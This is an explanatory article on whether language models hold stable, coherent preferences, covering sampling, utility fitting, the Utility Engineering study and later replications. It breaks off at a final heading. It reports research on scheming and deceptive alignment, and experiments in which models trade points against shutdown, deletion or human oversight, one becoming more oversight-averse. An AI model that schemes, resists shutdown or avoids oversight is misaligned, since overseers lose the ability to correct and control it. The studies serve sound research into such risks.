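# Do language models have the same preferences each time they are asked?

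## What does it mean for a model to have the same preferences each time?

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting what should come next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing, and then from further training in how to answer people. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When asked which of two tasks it would rather do, a model will usually pick one, and developers now ask models many such questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a 50-round tournament in which the company offered its models pairs of realistic tasks, drawn from a pool of 3,640, and turned the picks into ratings like those of chess players. Harmful tasks such as covert sabotage ranked at the bottom.

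How much we can learn from a choice like that depends partly on whether the model would make it again. People remember their earlier answers, which can influence their later ones. A language model starts each conversation with no memory of the others and samples its words at random, so researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, in many wordings, and see how consistent its answers are.

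### Episodes, samples and temperature

An episode is one self-contained run of a model, such as a chat with a user or a game of chess, with no memory of other runs. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive" episode and distinguishes it from the "incentivized" episode, the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training lasts from January to July, that period cannot exceed six months, whatever unit the trainers call an episode. Experiments on preferences mostly use intuitive episodes, in which the model answers a question in a fresh chat.

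A model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same, and a hundred fresh runs will give about seventy As. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.84 and 0.16. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so all hundred runs give A. This looks like a much firmer preference, although the model hasn't changed.

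Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can vary in practice. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly changes the total. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. For a one-letter answer at temperature 0, rounding can matter only when two options are almost tied. It matters more if the model reasons at length first, since everything after the first changed word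 builds on that word.

Although nothing passes from one episode to the other, the same preference can turn up in both because of the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and they are identical in both runs. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. If a model picks the same task on Monday and on Friday, its weights and the prompt have produced that pick twice. Assistants that seem to remember their users are only a partial exception, because they typically save notes and insert them into later prompts.

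Experimenters open a new chat for every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the decisions they make. They warn that asking for both in one session biases the result, because a model tends to keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If a model's answers agree within a single chat, this may show only that it could still see its first answer.

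### Preference, completeness, transitivity, utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "an agent prefers X to Y". Someone who likes tea has a preference only if they like it more than something else, such as coffee.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences. Some hold that preferences are states of mind, and that a machine without a mind can at most behave in ways we might describe as choosing. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, so they allow that a machine could have one. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more practical doubt that the model may be playing a character and giving the answer it predicts that character would give. Experimenters often use the word "preference" anyway,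 to mean a pattern in the model's choices. They can test whether that pattern holds without first settling what produces it.

The formal vocabulary comes from decision theory. Write x ≻ y for "x is preferable to y, for this chooser" and x ~ y for indifference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the paper behind the claim that utility functions emerge as models grow, start from two standard conditions:

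- Completeness: for any two distinct outcomes, either x ≻ y, or y ≻ x, or x ~ y.
- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

Completeness is more demanding than it looks, because being indifferent means ranking two options equally. Someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda may have no view on how the two losses compare, rather than being indifferent between them.

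Transitivity rules out cycles, and the classic argument against them is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers have contested the argument, which assumes she would always pay something for the next swap, but it shows why a cycle looks like a defect. Detecting a cycle reliably takes many questions. Three options make three pairs, and only two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking three times out of four.

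When preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, one can define a utility function U, which gives each option a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scoring three options 3, 2 and 1 describes the same preferences as scoring them 300, 2 and 1. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions "coherent".

### Four ways to ask again

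*Do LLMs have stable preferences* uses a list of tasks borrowed from an earlier Anthropic document. Two of them are to design a whimsical creature that could live in the deep ocean and to write a step-by-step guide to building a cheap portable water filter. Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of these it would rather complete, and it picks the creature.

The simplest check is to rerun the same prompt in new conversations and count the choices. If the model picks the same option 95 times in 100, the choice is steady. If it picks that option 55 times, it is close to indifferent, though a 55% lean that kept recurring would itself be a stable fact about the model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas with two possible decisions, with ten trials of each version at temperature 1. On plain reruns,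 about 3% of decisions differed from the model's usual one. Longer answers can't be tallied this way and have to be graded for similarity. Anthropic repeated whole interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and had another model grade how well the positions matched. The average was 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position.

A question reworded without changing its meaning, such as "Which of these would you prefer to work on?", should get the same answer as the original, and so should a prompt that lists the filter first. A change of answer caused only by which option comes first is called an order effect. Some answers would flip even if the same prompt were rerun, so the flip rate after rewording needs to be compared with the rerun rate. In the clinical experiment, paraphrases that altered between 20% and 100% of the words in a phrase produced average flip rates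 below 9%, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% on reruns. Reversing the ethical sense of the case changed the decisions far more often, as it should.

A third possibility is to change the method of asking. If the original question forced a choice between "creature" and "filter", with no neutral answer, the experimenter could instead ask for a mark out of ten for each task or let the model reply in its own words. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* compared free replies with forced choices in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using twelve tasks and five wordings of each comparison. Tasks that rated above "do nothing" in one format also did so in the other, but the sizes of the ratings differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error could explain. Part of the gap arose because both models often refused to choose between two unpleasant tasks when the format allowed it, so the two formats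 do not measure quite the same thing.

The remaining test is to watch what the model does in another episode. A researcher could give it both briefs with time for only one and see which it starts, or assign the filter guide in one run and the creature in another and compare how often it stops early. The LessWrong experiment did not test this, because its models only said which task they would take on and never did the work.

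That last step moves from stated preference, what a model says it prefers when asked, to revealed preference, what an observer infers from what the model does or decides in a concrete situation. Gu and colleagues pair general questions with concrete scenarios. One question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, yes or no. In the matching scenario, an engineer walks into a room and the model fills in whether "she" or "he" spoke. A model that answers yes to the question and always picks "he" in the scenario has a stated preference that doesn't match its decisions.

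Researchers disagree about which preferences are stated and which are revealed. Mazeika and colleagues class forced choices between two described outcomes as stated preferences, while the LessWrong post treats very similar data as revealing the model's inclinations. Economists had the same difficulty with people, because an answer to a question can count either as a report of the speaker's state of mind or as behaviour. It seems safer to classify a preference by what the model had to do. A model that answers "the creature" is making a statement about a task, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

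### Coherent within a framing, inconsistent between framings

Coherence and consistency are easy to confuse. A set of choices is coherent if the choices fit together, for instance by containing no cycles. A model is consistent if it gives the same preference again when someone reruns, rewords or reframes the question. To illustrate the difference, suppose we add a third task, writing a short philosophical poem, and ask the model about every pair twice, once with the bare question and once after a sentence saying that the model works for a disaster-relief charity.

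| Pair on offer | Pick with the bare question | Pick after the charity sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Creature or poem | Creature | Poem |
| Poem or filter | Poem | Filter |
| Creature or filter | Creature | Filter |
| Resulting ranking | Creature ≻ poem ≻ filter | Filter ≻ poem ≻ creature |
| Utilities that fit (creature, poem, filter) | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The ranking in each column is complete and transitive, so a utility function fits it perfectly. But the two rankings are exact opposites, so no single function fits both. An experimenter who pooled the columns in equal numbers would find every pair split 50–50 and might conclude that the model had no preferences. A model could also have the same cyclic preferences in every framing, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its preferences would then be perfectly consistent across framings but still incoherent, because no utility function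 can fit a cycle.

Real framing effects are rarely this clean. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same odds to seven models as gains or as losses, and the framing shifted the advice of all seven, by very different amounts. The effect persisted in the three models that also received the scenarios as ordinary conversation. Reframing a prompt also does more than reword it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the deployment context, the setting in which the prompt places the model, significantly shifted decisions in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for a paraphrase. But some framings have no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. *Framing Matters* (2026) subtracted the decision flips that paraphrase alone produces and found that value-laden narration added about 21 percentage points, while more vivid narration added none.

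Some reversals are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would happily stay for tea but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the added option has taught the visitor something about the host. Similarly, a mention of disaster relief is arguably a reason to pick the water filter, in which case the two columns show answers to different questions. But stating the same odds in different words gives no reason to choose differently. People aren't an especially demanding standard for consistency either, since some psychologists think people form their overall preferences as they answer a question and are influenced by how it is asked.

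Much of the interest in whether a model's preferences stay the same comes from a worry about deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model behaves well in training or tests in order to pursue a different aim later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* lists several requirements for this, including that the model cares about what happens after the episode ends. On one view, such a plan needs an aim that recurs, because good behaviour in today's run serves the aim only if some later run, with no memory of the plan, has the same aim and acts on it. On another view, training may leave a model with less unified aims. Carlsmith allows for "messy" goal-directedness, made up of heuristics, patterns of attention and impulses. If the context decides which of these are active, the model's aims would shift from one prompt to the next, and a plan begun in one episode might not continue in another.

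## Can a model's choices be described by one utility function?

The main evidence that a language model might have unified aims comes from *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025. They had models choose between hundreds of unrelated outcomes, two at a time, and found that a single utility function could predict most of each model's choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. They concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Some of the values they calculated were alarming. By their figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

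### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some are about the model itself ("You receive a kayak"), others about public affairs ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%") or catastrophes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two descriptions at a time, presented as observations about the world, asked which implied state it would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. They also presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so that always picking "A" would count as a 50–50 split.

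The paper's main text gives a total of 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, but an appendix lists 33 models used in most of the experiments. These range from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to a Llama model with 405 billion. The newest, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, date from 2024.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take almost 2.5 million answers per model, so the software chooses pairs as it goes. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and estimates the utilities from those answers. It then looks for pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, asks the model about them, and estimates the utilities again. Pairs with close utilities are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict.

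If every outcome had one fixed utility, a model would pick the better of two every time. A real model might pick the kayak in 14 answers out of 20. Statisticians handle this with a random utility model, in which each option has a value plus some random noise and the chooser takes whichever total is higher. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian version, where the utility of an outcome on any one occasion comes from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

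P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a cloud storage account has a mean of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6. The variances add up to 1, and the square root of 1 is 1, so the probability is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. The fitted model predicts that the kayak will win about 73 times in 100. If both variances were 2, the same difference in means would give Φ(0.3), which is about 0.62. Large variances mean weak preferences, even where the means are in a clear order.

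Choices don't have to fit this model, which describes all 124,750 pairs with 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It also can't represent cycles, because the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen. If a language model's choices contained many cycles, the fitted numbers would poorly predict its choices on pairs that the researchers had left out of the fit.

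### What changed with scale

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Higher-scoring models were more decisive, meaning their answers to a given pair were further from 50–50. The researchers interpreted this as increasing completeness, since a decisive model has a preference on more pairs. But a model could be decisive about every pair and still have inconsistent preferences, so they also looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

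Mazeika and colleagues drew triples of outcomes at random and measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate fell steeply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

How much consistency a cycle rate below 1% requires depends on how the paper counted cycles, and the appendix it cites for the method gives no formula. It could have taken the majority choice for each pair and looked for cycles among the majorities, or treated the percentages as probabilities and calculated how often three single answers would form a cycle. Coin tosses would give a rate of 25% under either method, but weak preferences would give very different rates. Suppose a model picks A over B in 60% of answers, B over C in 60%, and A over C in 69%, which is what the Thurstonian formula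 gives for evenly spaced means and equal variances. Its majority choices never form a cycle, but its single answers do about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69), close to the rate for coin tosses. A caption in the paper mentions cycles "in sampled preferences", which suggests the second method but doesn't settle it. If the paper used that method, a rate below 1% means that the largest models gave the same answer to most questions almost every time.

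The choice of outcomes probably also made cycles rarer. A cycle is likely only among outcomes of similar value, and a random triple from this list will often contain something like the asteroid, which loses to nearly everything.

The Thurstonian fit also improved with scale. In larger models, the fitted utilities more often predicted which option the model favoured in pairs not used for the fit. The researchers then trained linear probes, which predict an outcome's fitted utility from a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes internally while reading a text. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. So these models contain information about the ranking, although a probe can't establish that a model uses it when choosing.

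A ranking depends only on the order of the utilities, but lotteries also test whether the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0. For a chooser who maximises expected utility, a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries like this and found that a lottery's utility was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in more capable models. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

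A related test used 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or a bad ending with stated probabilities. In larger models, the value of a starting situation depended more closely on its likely ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities absurd, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely. This is fairly good evidence that the utilities depend on what the models have learned about cause and effect. A model that rated phrases only by how pleasant they sound would have rated hard work the same in both versions.

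The last of these tests replaced the A/B format with open-ended answers to hypothetical questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The researchers estimated the model's utility for saving each relevant painting and checked whether its answer named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did this in over 60% of questions. With five paintings to choose from, random picks would score 20%, so answers in the two formats are clearly related. In the remaining questions, the models named an option that their own utility function ranked lower.

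A retraining experiment suggests that the link between a model's forced choices and its open-ended answers mostly persists when its preferences change substantially. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to answer forced choices as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model named its top-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended questions before the training and in 30.0% afterwards.

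Larger models may make more orderly choices only because they understand the questions better. A very small model misreads questions and gives erratic answers to all sorts of prompts, so its choices would become more orderly with size even if its preferences stayed the same. These tests don't rule out this explanation, and neither do the probes, since larger models represent most things more clearly. If so, the trend shows that forced choices measure preferences better in large models than in small ones.

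### Ten lives for one

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome, for instance the number saved from terminal illness in a given country. For each country X they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are the slope and intercept for that country. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Where the curve fitted badly, the item was left out.

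An exchange rate shows how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. If the two curves have the same slope a and intercepts b₁ and b₂, setting them equal gives N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose both slopes are 1 and Japan's intercept is 2.3 higher than that of the United States. Since e^2.3 is about 10, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, and a hundred have the same utility as ten. If the slopes differed, the ratio would change with the number of lives, so there would be no single exchange rate.

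The ratio depends on the slope as much as on the intercepts. With slopes of 0.2 and an intercept gap of only 0.46, the ratio is again ten, because 0.46/0.2 is 2.3. But under the Thurstonian formula with variances of 0.5, the first model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 99% of the time, and the second only about 68% of the time. The second model's ratio is large mainly because the number of lives has so little effect on its choices that it takes ten times as many lives to offset a mild lean towards one country. An exchange rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a strong national preference from a mild one combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

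For GPT-4o, the curves gave a ratio of about ten between the United States and Japan, and a similar ratio between Christians and atheists, with atheists valued more. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The authors note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

It is much less clear whether the ratio predicts how GPT-4o would act. In the experiment, GPT-4o chose which of two observations implied the better state of the world, and the ratio came from a curve fitted to thousands of these one-letter answers. GPT-4o never had to decide whether to let ten Americans die or how to divide a supply of medicine between two hospitals, so the experiment did not test whether it "would trade ten lives for one." A consistent ranking of nationalities is still an ugly finding, because it could affect the model's advice in ways nobody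 notices.

In a test more directly relevant to scheming, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and had the models rank these futures alongside the ordinary outcomes. Larger models tended to rank a future lower when the reversed preference was stronger. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that present models resist changes to their values.

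### What a good fit leaves open

The utilities summarise many answers and can make them look more consistent than they are. If the rate at which a model picks the kayak over the storage account stays at 60%, the kayak has the higher mean utility and clearly ranks higher. Yet two fresh answers will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a person using the model, who normally asks once, would get the lower-ranked option 40% of the time. The model could also be following one ordering in some runs and the opposite ordering in others, with the 60% reflecting the mix. Mazeika and colleagues said explicitly that they were modelling probabilities, but the word "values" can lead readers to imagine something firmer than a tendency. Larger models are more decisive, so fewer of their pairs are near 60–40.

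A model may rank options consistently without pursuing the ones it ranks highly. The arithmetic that turns its pairwise choices into utilities also turns chess results into ratings, and a chess rating doesn't cause a player's moves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, pursue what they rank highly. The paper first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. These utilities predicted the preferred option in held-out pairs 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% of the time in the worst of the 28 fits.

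Zhou and Ackerman then told the same models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges who could not see which outcome was promised compared the two versions and preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the choice of outcome made no detectable difference.

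The models could have done better work, because the work they produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Perhaps the sponsor wasn't convincing, but attaching a harmful cause to the prize lowered the quality of the work, so the prize had some effect. The simplest reading is that the ranking described how these models answer questions about outcomes and had little to do with how hard they worked to bring those outcomes about.

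Utility functions can be useful on a smaller scale, for decisions of a single kind. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a disease. Separately, they asked the models to decide whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then used another random utility model to fit the penalties that best explained the decisions. If the penalty for a missed disease is four times the penalty for a false alarm, for example, a consistent doctor who can't defer should diagnose whenever the probability is above one in five. The fitted penalties let the researchers check each decision against what a consistent decision-maker with the same beliefs would have done.

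GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout showed substantial but imperfect consistency by this standard. They were poor at stating how much weight their own decisions gave to different outcomes, and at changing those weights on request. So a function fitted to a model's decisions can describe them better than the model's own account does. But the function covers only one kind of decision. If it was fitted to decisions about heart disease, it gives no reason to expect the same weights in decisions about another subject, such as kayaks.

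### Shutdown and deletion against points

Most of the 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, would make no difference to a language model. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, chose consequences that might matter to one. They told eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game where each number earned that many points and the goal was to maximise points. In one version, picking 3 would also bring a period of shutdown, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In four others, the penalty was deletion of the model's weights, loss of capabilities, human oversight or less computing power. In a sixth, the model would get free time for picking 2.

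The researchers ran each intensity 50 times, for 550 answers per combination of model and consequence. A model that trades off shutdown against points should take the points when the shutdown is short and give them up as it gets longer, which could happen gradually or at a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this pattern when the threat was deletion, taking the points until the chance of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any chance of deletion above zero.

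Mikaelson and colleagues found such patterns, which they classed as coherent, in only five of the 48 combinations (10.4%). Another 17 showed what they called weak trade-offs, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-offs. In 45.8% of combinations, the choices changed irregularly as the intensity rose. They concluded that current systems lack unified preference structures, nearly the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues had concluded nine months earlier.

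The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 is following instructions. Its preferences are also coherent, since "more points, whatever else happens" is a complete and transitive ranking. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, including all six for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the choices didn't vary with intensity. These models may have no preferences about shutdown, or they may put the user's instruction first, and the game can't show which.

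To count as coherent, a model's share of point-maximising answers also had to move in one direction through all eleven intensities. Nine of the 17 "weak" combinations failed even though their shares swung by 80 percentage points or more. Chance alone could cause some of these failures. With 50 answers per intensity, the standard error is about 7 points for a share near one half and about 10 points for the difference between two such neighbouring shares. If the true share fell by 10 points at every step, the measured share would still rise at about one in six of the steps near the middle.

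One of the prompts also mislabels its scale for losing capabilities, which runs from "no shutdown time" to the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently because someone copied the wording from another prompt. The only combination that earned the top classification, a smooth and large trade-off, was Gemini 2.5 Pro with this prompt.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspected that a model might avoid shutdown only to keep earning points in later rounds, so in a follow-up experiment they added a sentence saying that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. GPT-5 no longer responded reliably to the loss of capabilities, as one would expect if it had been avoiding that loss to earn points later. But GPT-4o became much more averse to oversight, giving up points to avoid it at an intensity of 3.8, compared with 7.3 before. It is difficult to think of a stable set of aims that would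 make human oversight matter more in the last round of the game.

### The same question in newer models

The models behind the original trend all date from 2024 or earlier. In August 2026, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues reported a replication in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also made the choice less hypothetical. In one experiment, a model saw two questions like those people post on Quora, picked the one it would prefer to answer, and then had to answer it. A second experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and the model had to start work on the task it chose.

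The same trend appeared on the Quora questions. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67. The strength of preference, measured as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50–50, rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the professional tasks. Capability therefore accounts for under half of the variation between models in how often cycles occur, and for about a quarter to a third of the variation in strength.

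Some of the trend in cycles comes from models that favour an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the two options in each trial and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing at random and produces a cycle in about a quarter of triples. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation on Quora questions weakened slightly, to −0.60 across 14 models. On the professional tasks it shrank to −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from no trend.

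Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered figures as more representative because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the concern is how a model behaves. But the filtered figures are a closer test of the claim made by Mazeika and colleagues, who had cancelled out the effect of position by pooling both orders. With those figures, the replication succeeds on one set of materials and is inconclusive on the other.

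In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found no such trend. They point out that philosophers have long thought it easy to represent a fixed set of choices with a utility function, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. So they took outcomes from the original list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. A made-up example would be a ladder that runs from a derelict apartment to an immaculate one. They audited the ladders using GPT-5.5 as a judge and kept 100 whose order was clear.

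They then compared every rung with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder. If a model prefers the ordinary apartment to a horse, it should also prefer the immaculate apartment to the horse. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle: immaculate over ordinary, ordinary over horse, horse over immaculate. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes if it never falls from one rung to the next. Across 16 models, 58.1% of curves passed on average.

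Larger models did not reliably pass more often. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full-sized GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, with Mini still the highest. Size also made little difference in the fits by Zhou and Ackerman, where Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, reached an average held-out accuracy of 93.6%, against 93.8% for the much larger GLM-5.1. Among recent models, even small ones seem to make choices that a utility function can predict, so this measure no longer separates them by size.

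The ladder test's 58% pass rate is much lower than the 94% held-out accuracy, but the ladder test is harder. Each curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If falls were independent, a 58% pass rate would require each step to go the right way about 91% of the time. The steps also compare near neighbours, where mistakes are most likely, while a typical pair from the original list might compare an asteroid with a kayak. The test is lenient in one respect, because a curve also passes if the ladder loses to the fixed outcome at every rung.

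So a model can have a stable order among outcomes that differ a great deal, such as mass death and a kayak, and an unreliable one among outcomes that are close. For many purposes the broad order matters more. But the exchange rates depend on small differences in utility between similar outcomes, such as saving nine lives and saving ten, and the ladders showed the most disorder among outcomes like these.

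## Does a model choose the same way when the same question is run again?

At temperature 0, a model choosing between two options nearly always makes the same choice when asked again. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which of two films they preferred, and repeated the question ten times for a sample of pairs. Depending on the model, between 95.9% and 100% of the answers matched the model's most common answer for that pair. Three models never changed an answer in 400 calls.

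Jee and Shaw also had each model rank 200 films five separate times, using 4,000 comparisons each time. The average correlation between a model's rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Since single answers hardly varied, most of the difference probably arose because the questions were not the same each time. Each ranking used at most about a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs, and the software shuffled which film came first.

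Answers vary more at higher temperatures, although their averages can stay steady. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the mean utilities they fitted correlated above 0.99 across settings. But the same average can come from two kinds of variation. A model that picks a kayak over a cloud storage account in 60% of runs may have a single noisy ranking, or it may alternate between two opposite rankings, in which case two runs could reflect different priorities.

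Rerunning this one question can't show which account is right, because both predict 60% no matter how many times it is asked. Questions about three or more options can help, because a single noisy ranking allows only some combinations of percentages.

### What a single noisy ranking predicts

A common description of a noisy ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. It gives each option i a score θᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

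P(i ≻ j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

How often one option beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time.

A beats C more often than it beats B because the gap is wider. Any model with one score per option and the same independent noise for every option has this property, which statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity. Write p_AB for the rate at which A beats B. If p_AB and p_BC are both at least one half, then

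p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC)

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that p_AC is at least one half. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the three rates break the strong condition but satisfy the weak one. If A beats C 40% of the time, they break both conditions, and the model has a majority cycle, in which most answers favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

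### Seven models and fifty items

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used four tasks with 50 items each. In the two opinion tasks, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected human votes on such dilemmas. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

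The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders. Half of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. They then sorted the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they measured how far the rates fell short of the strong condition, and averaged the shortfalls:

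D = average of max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 )

With rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, the shortfall is 0.13. With 73%, 73% and 88%, it is zero.

Even a model with one noisy ranking would show some shortfall, because rates estimated from a limited number of answers will be slightly wrong. To estimate how much to expect, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the win rate from the gap in Borda counts, requiring only that the rate never falls as the gap grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task.

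The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Differences between wordings could have caused the excess in the pooled answers, which would mix two rankings if a model ranked jokes one way in the role of a comedian and another way without it.

The excess over simulated noise varied widely in size. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median excess was 0.0002, which is detectable but negligible. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine it was 0.092, so the typical triple fell about nine percentage points further short than noise would explain. The method uses gaps in Borda count in place of gaps in score, which is accurate only if the scores are fairly close together, so the very small excesses shouldn't carry much weight.

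Some choices went beyond a strong violation and formed a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

### Several rankings instead of one

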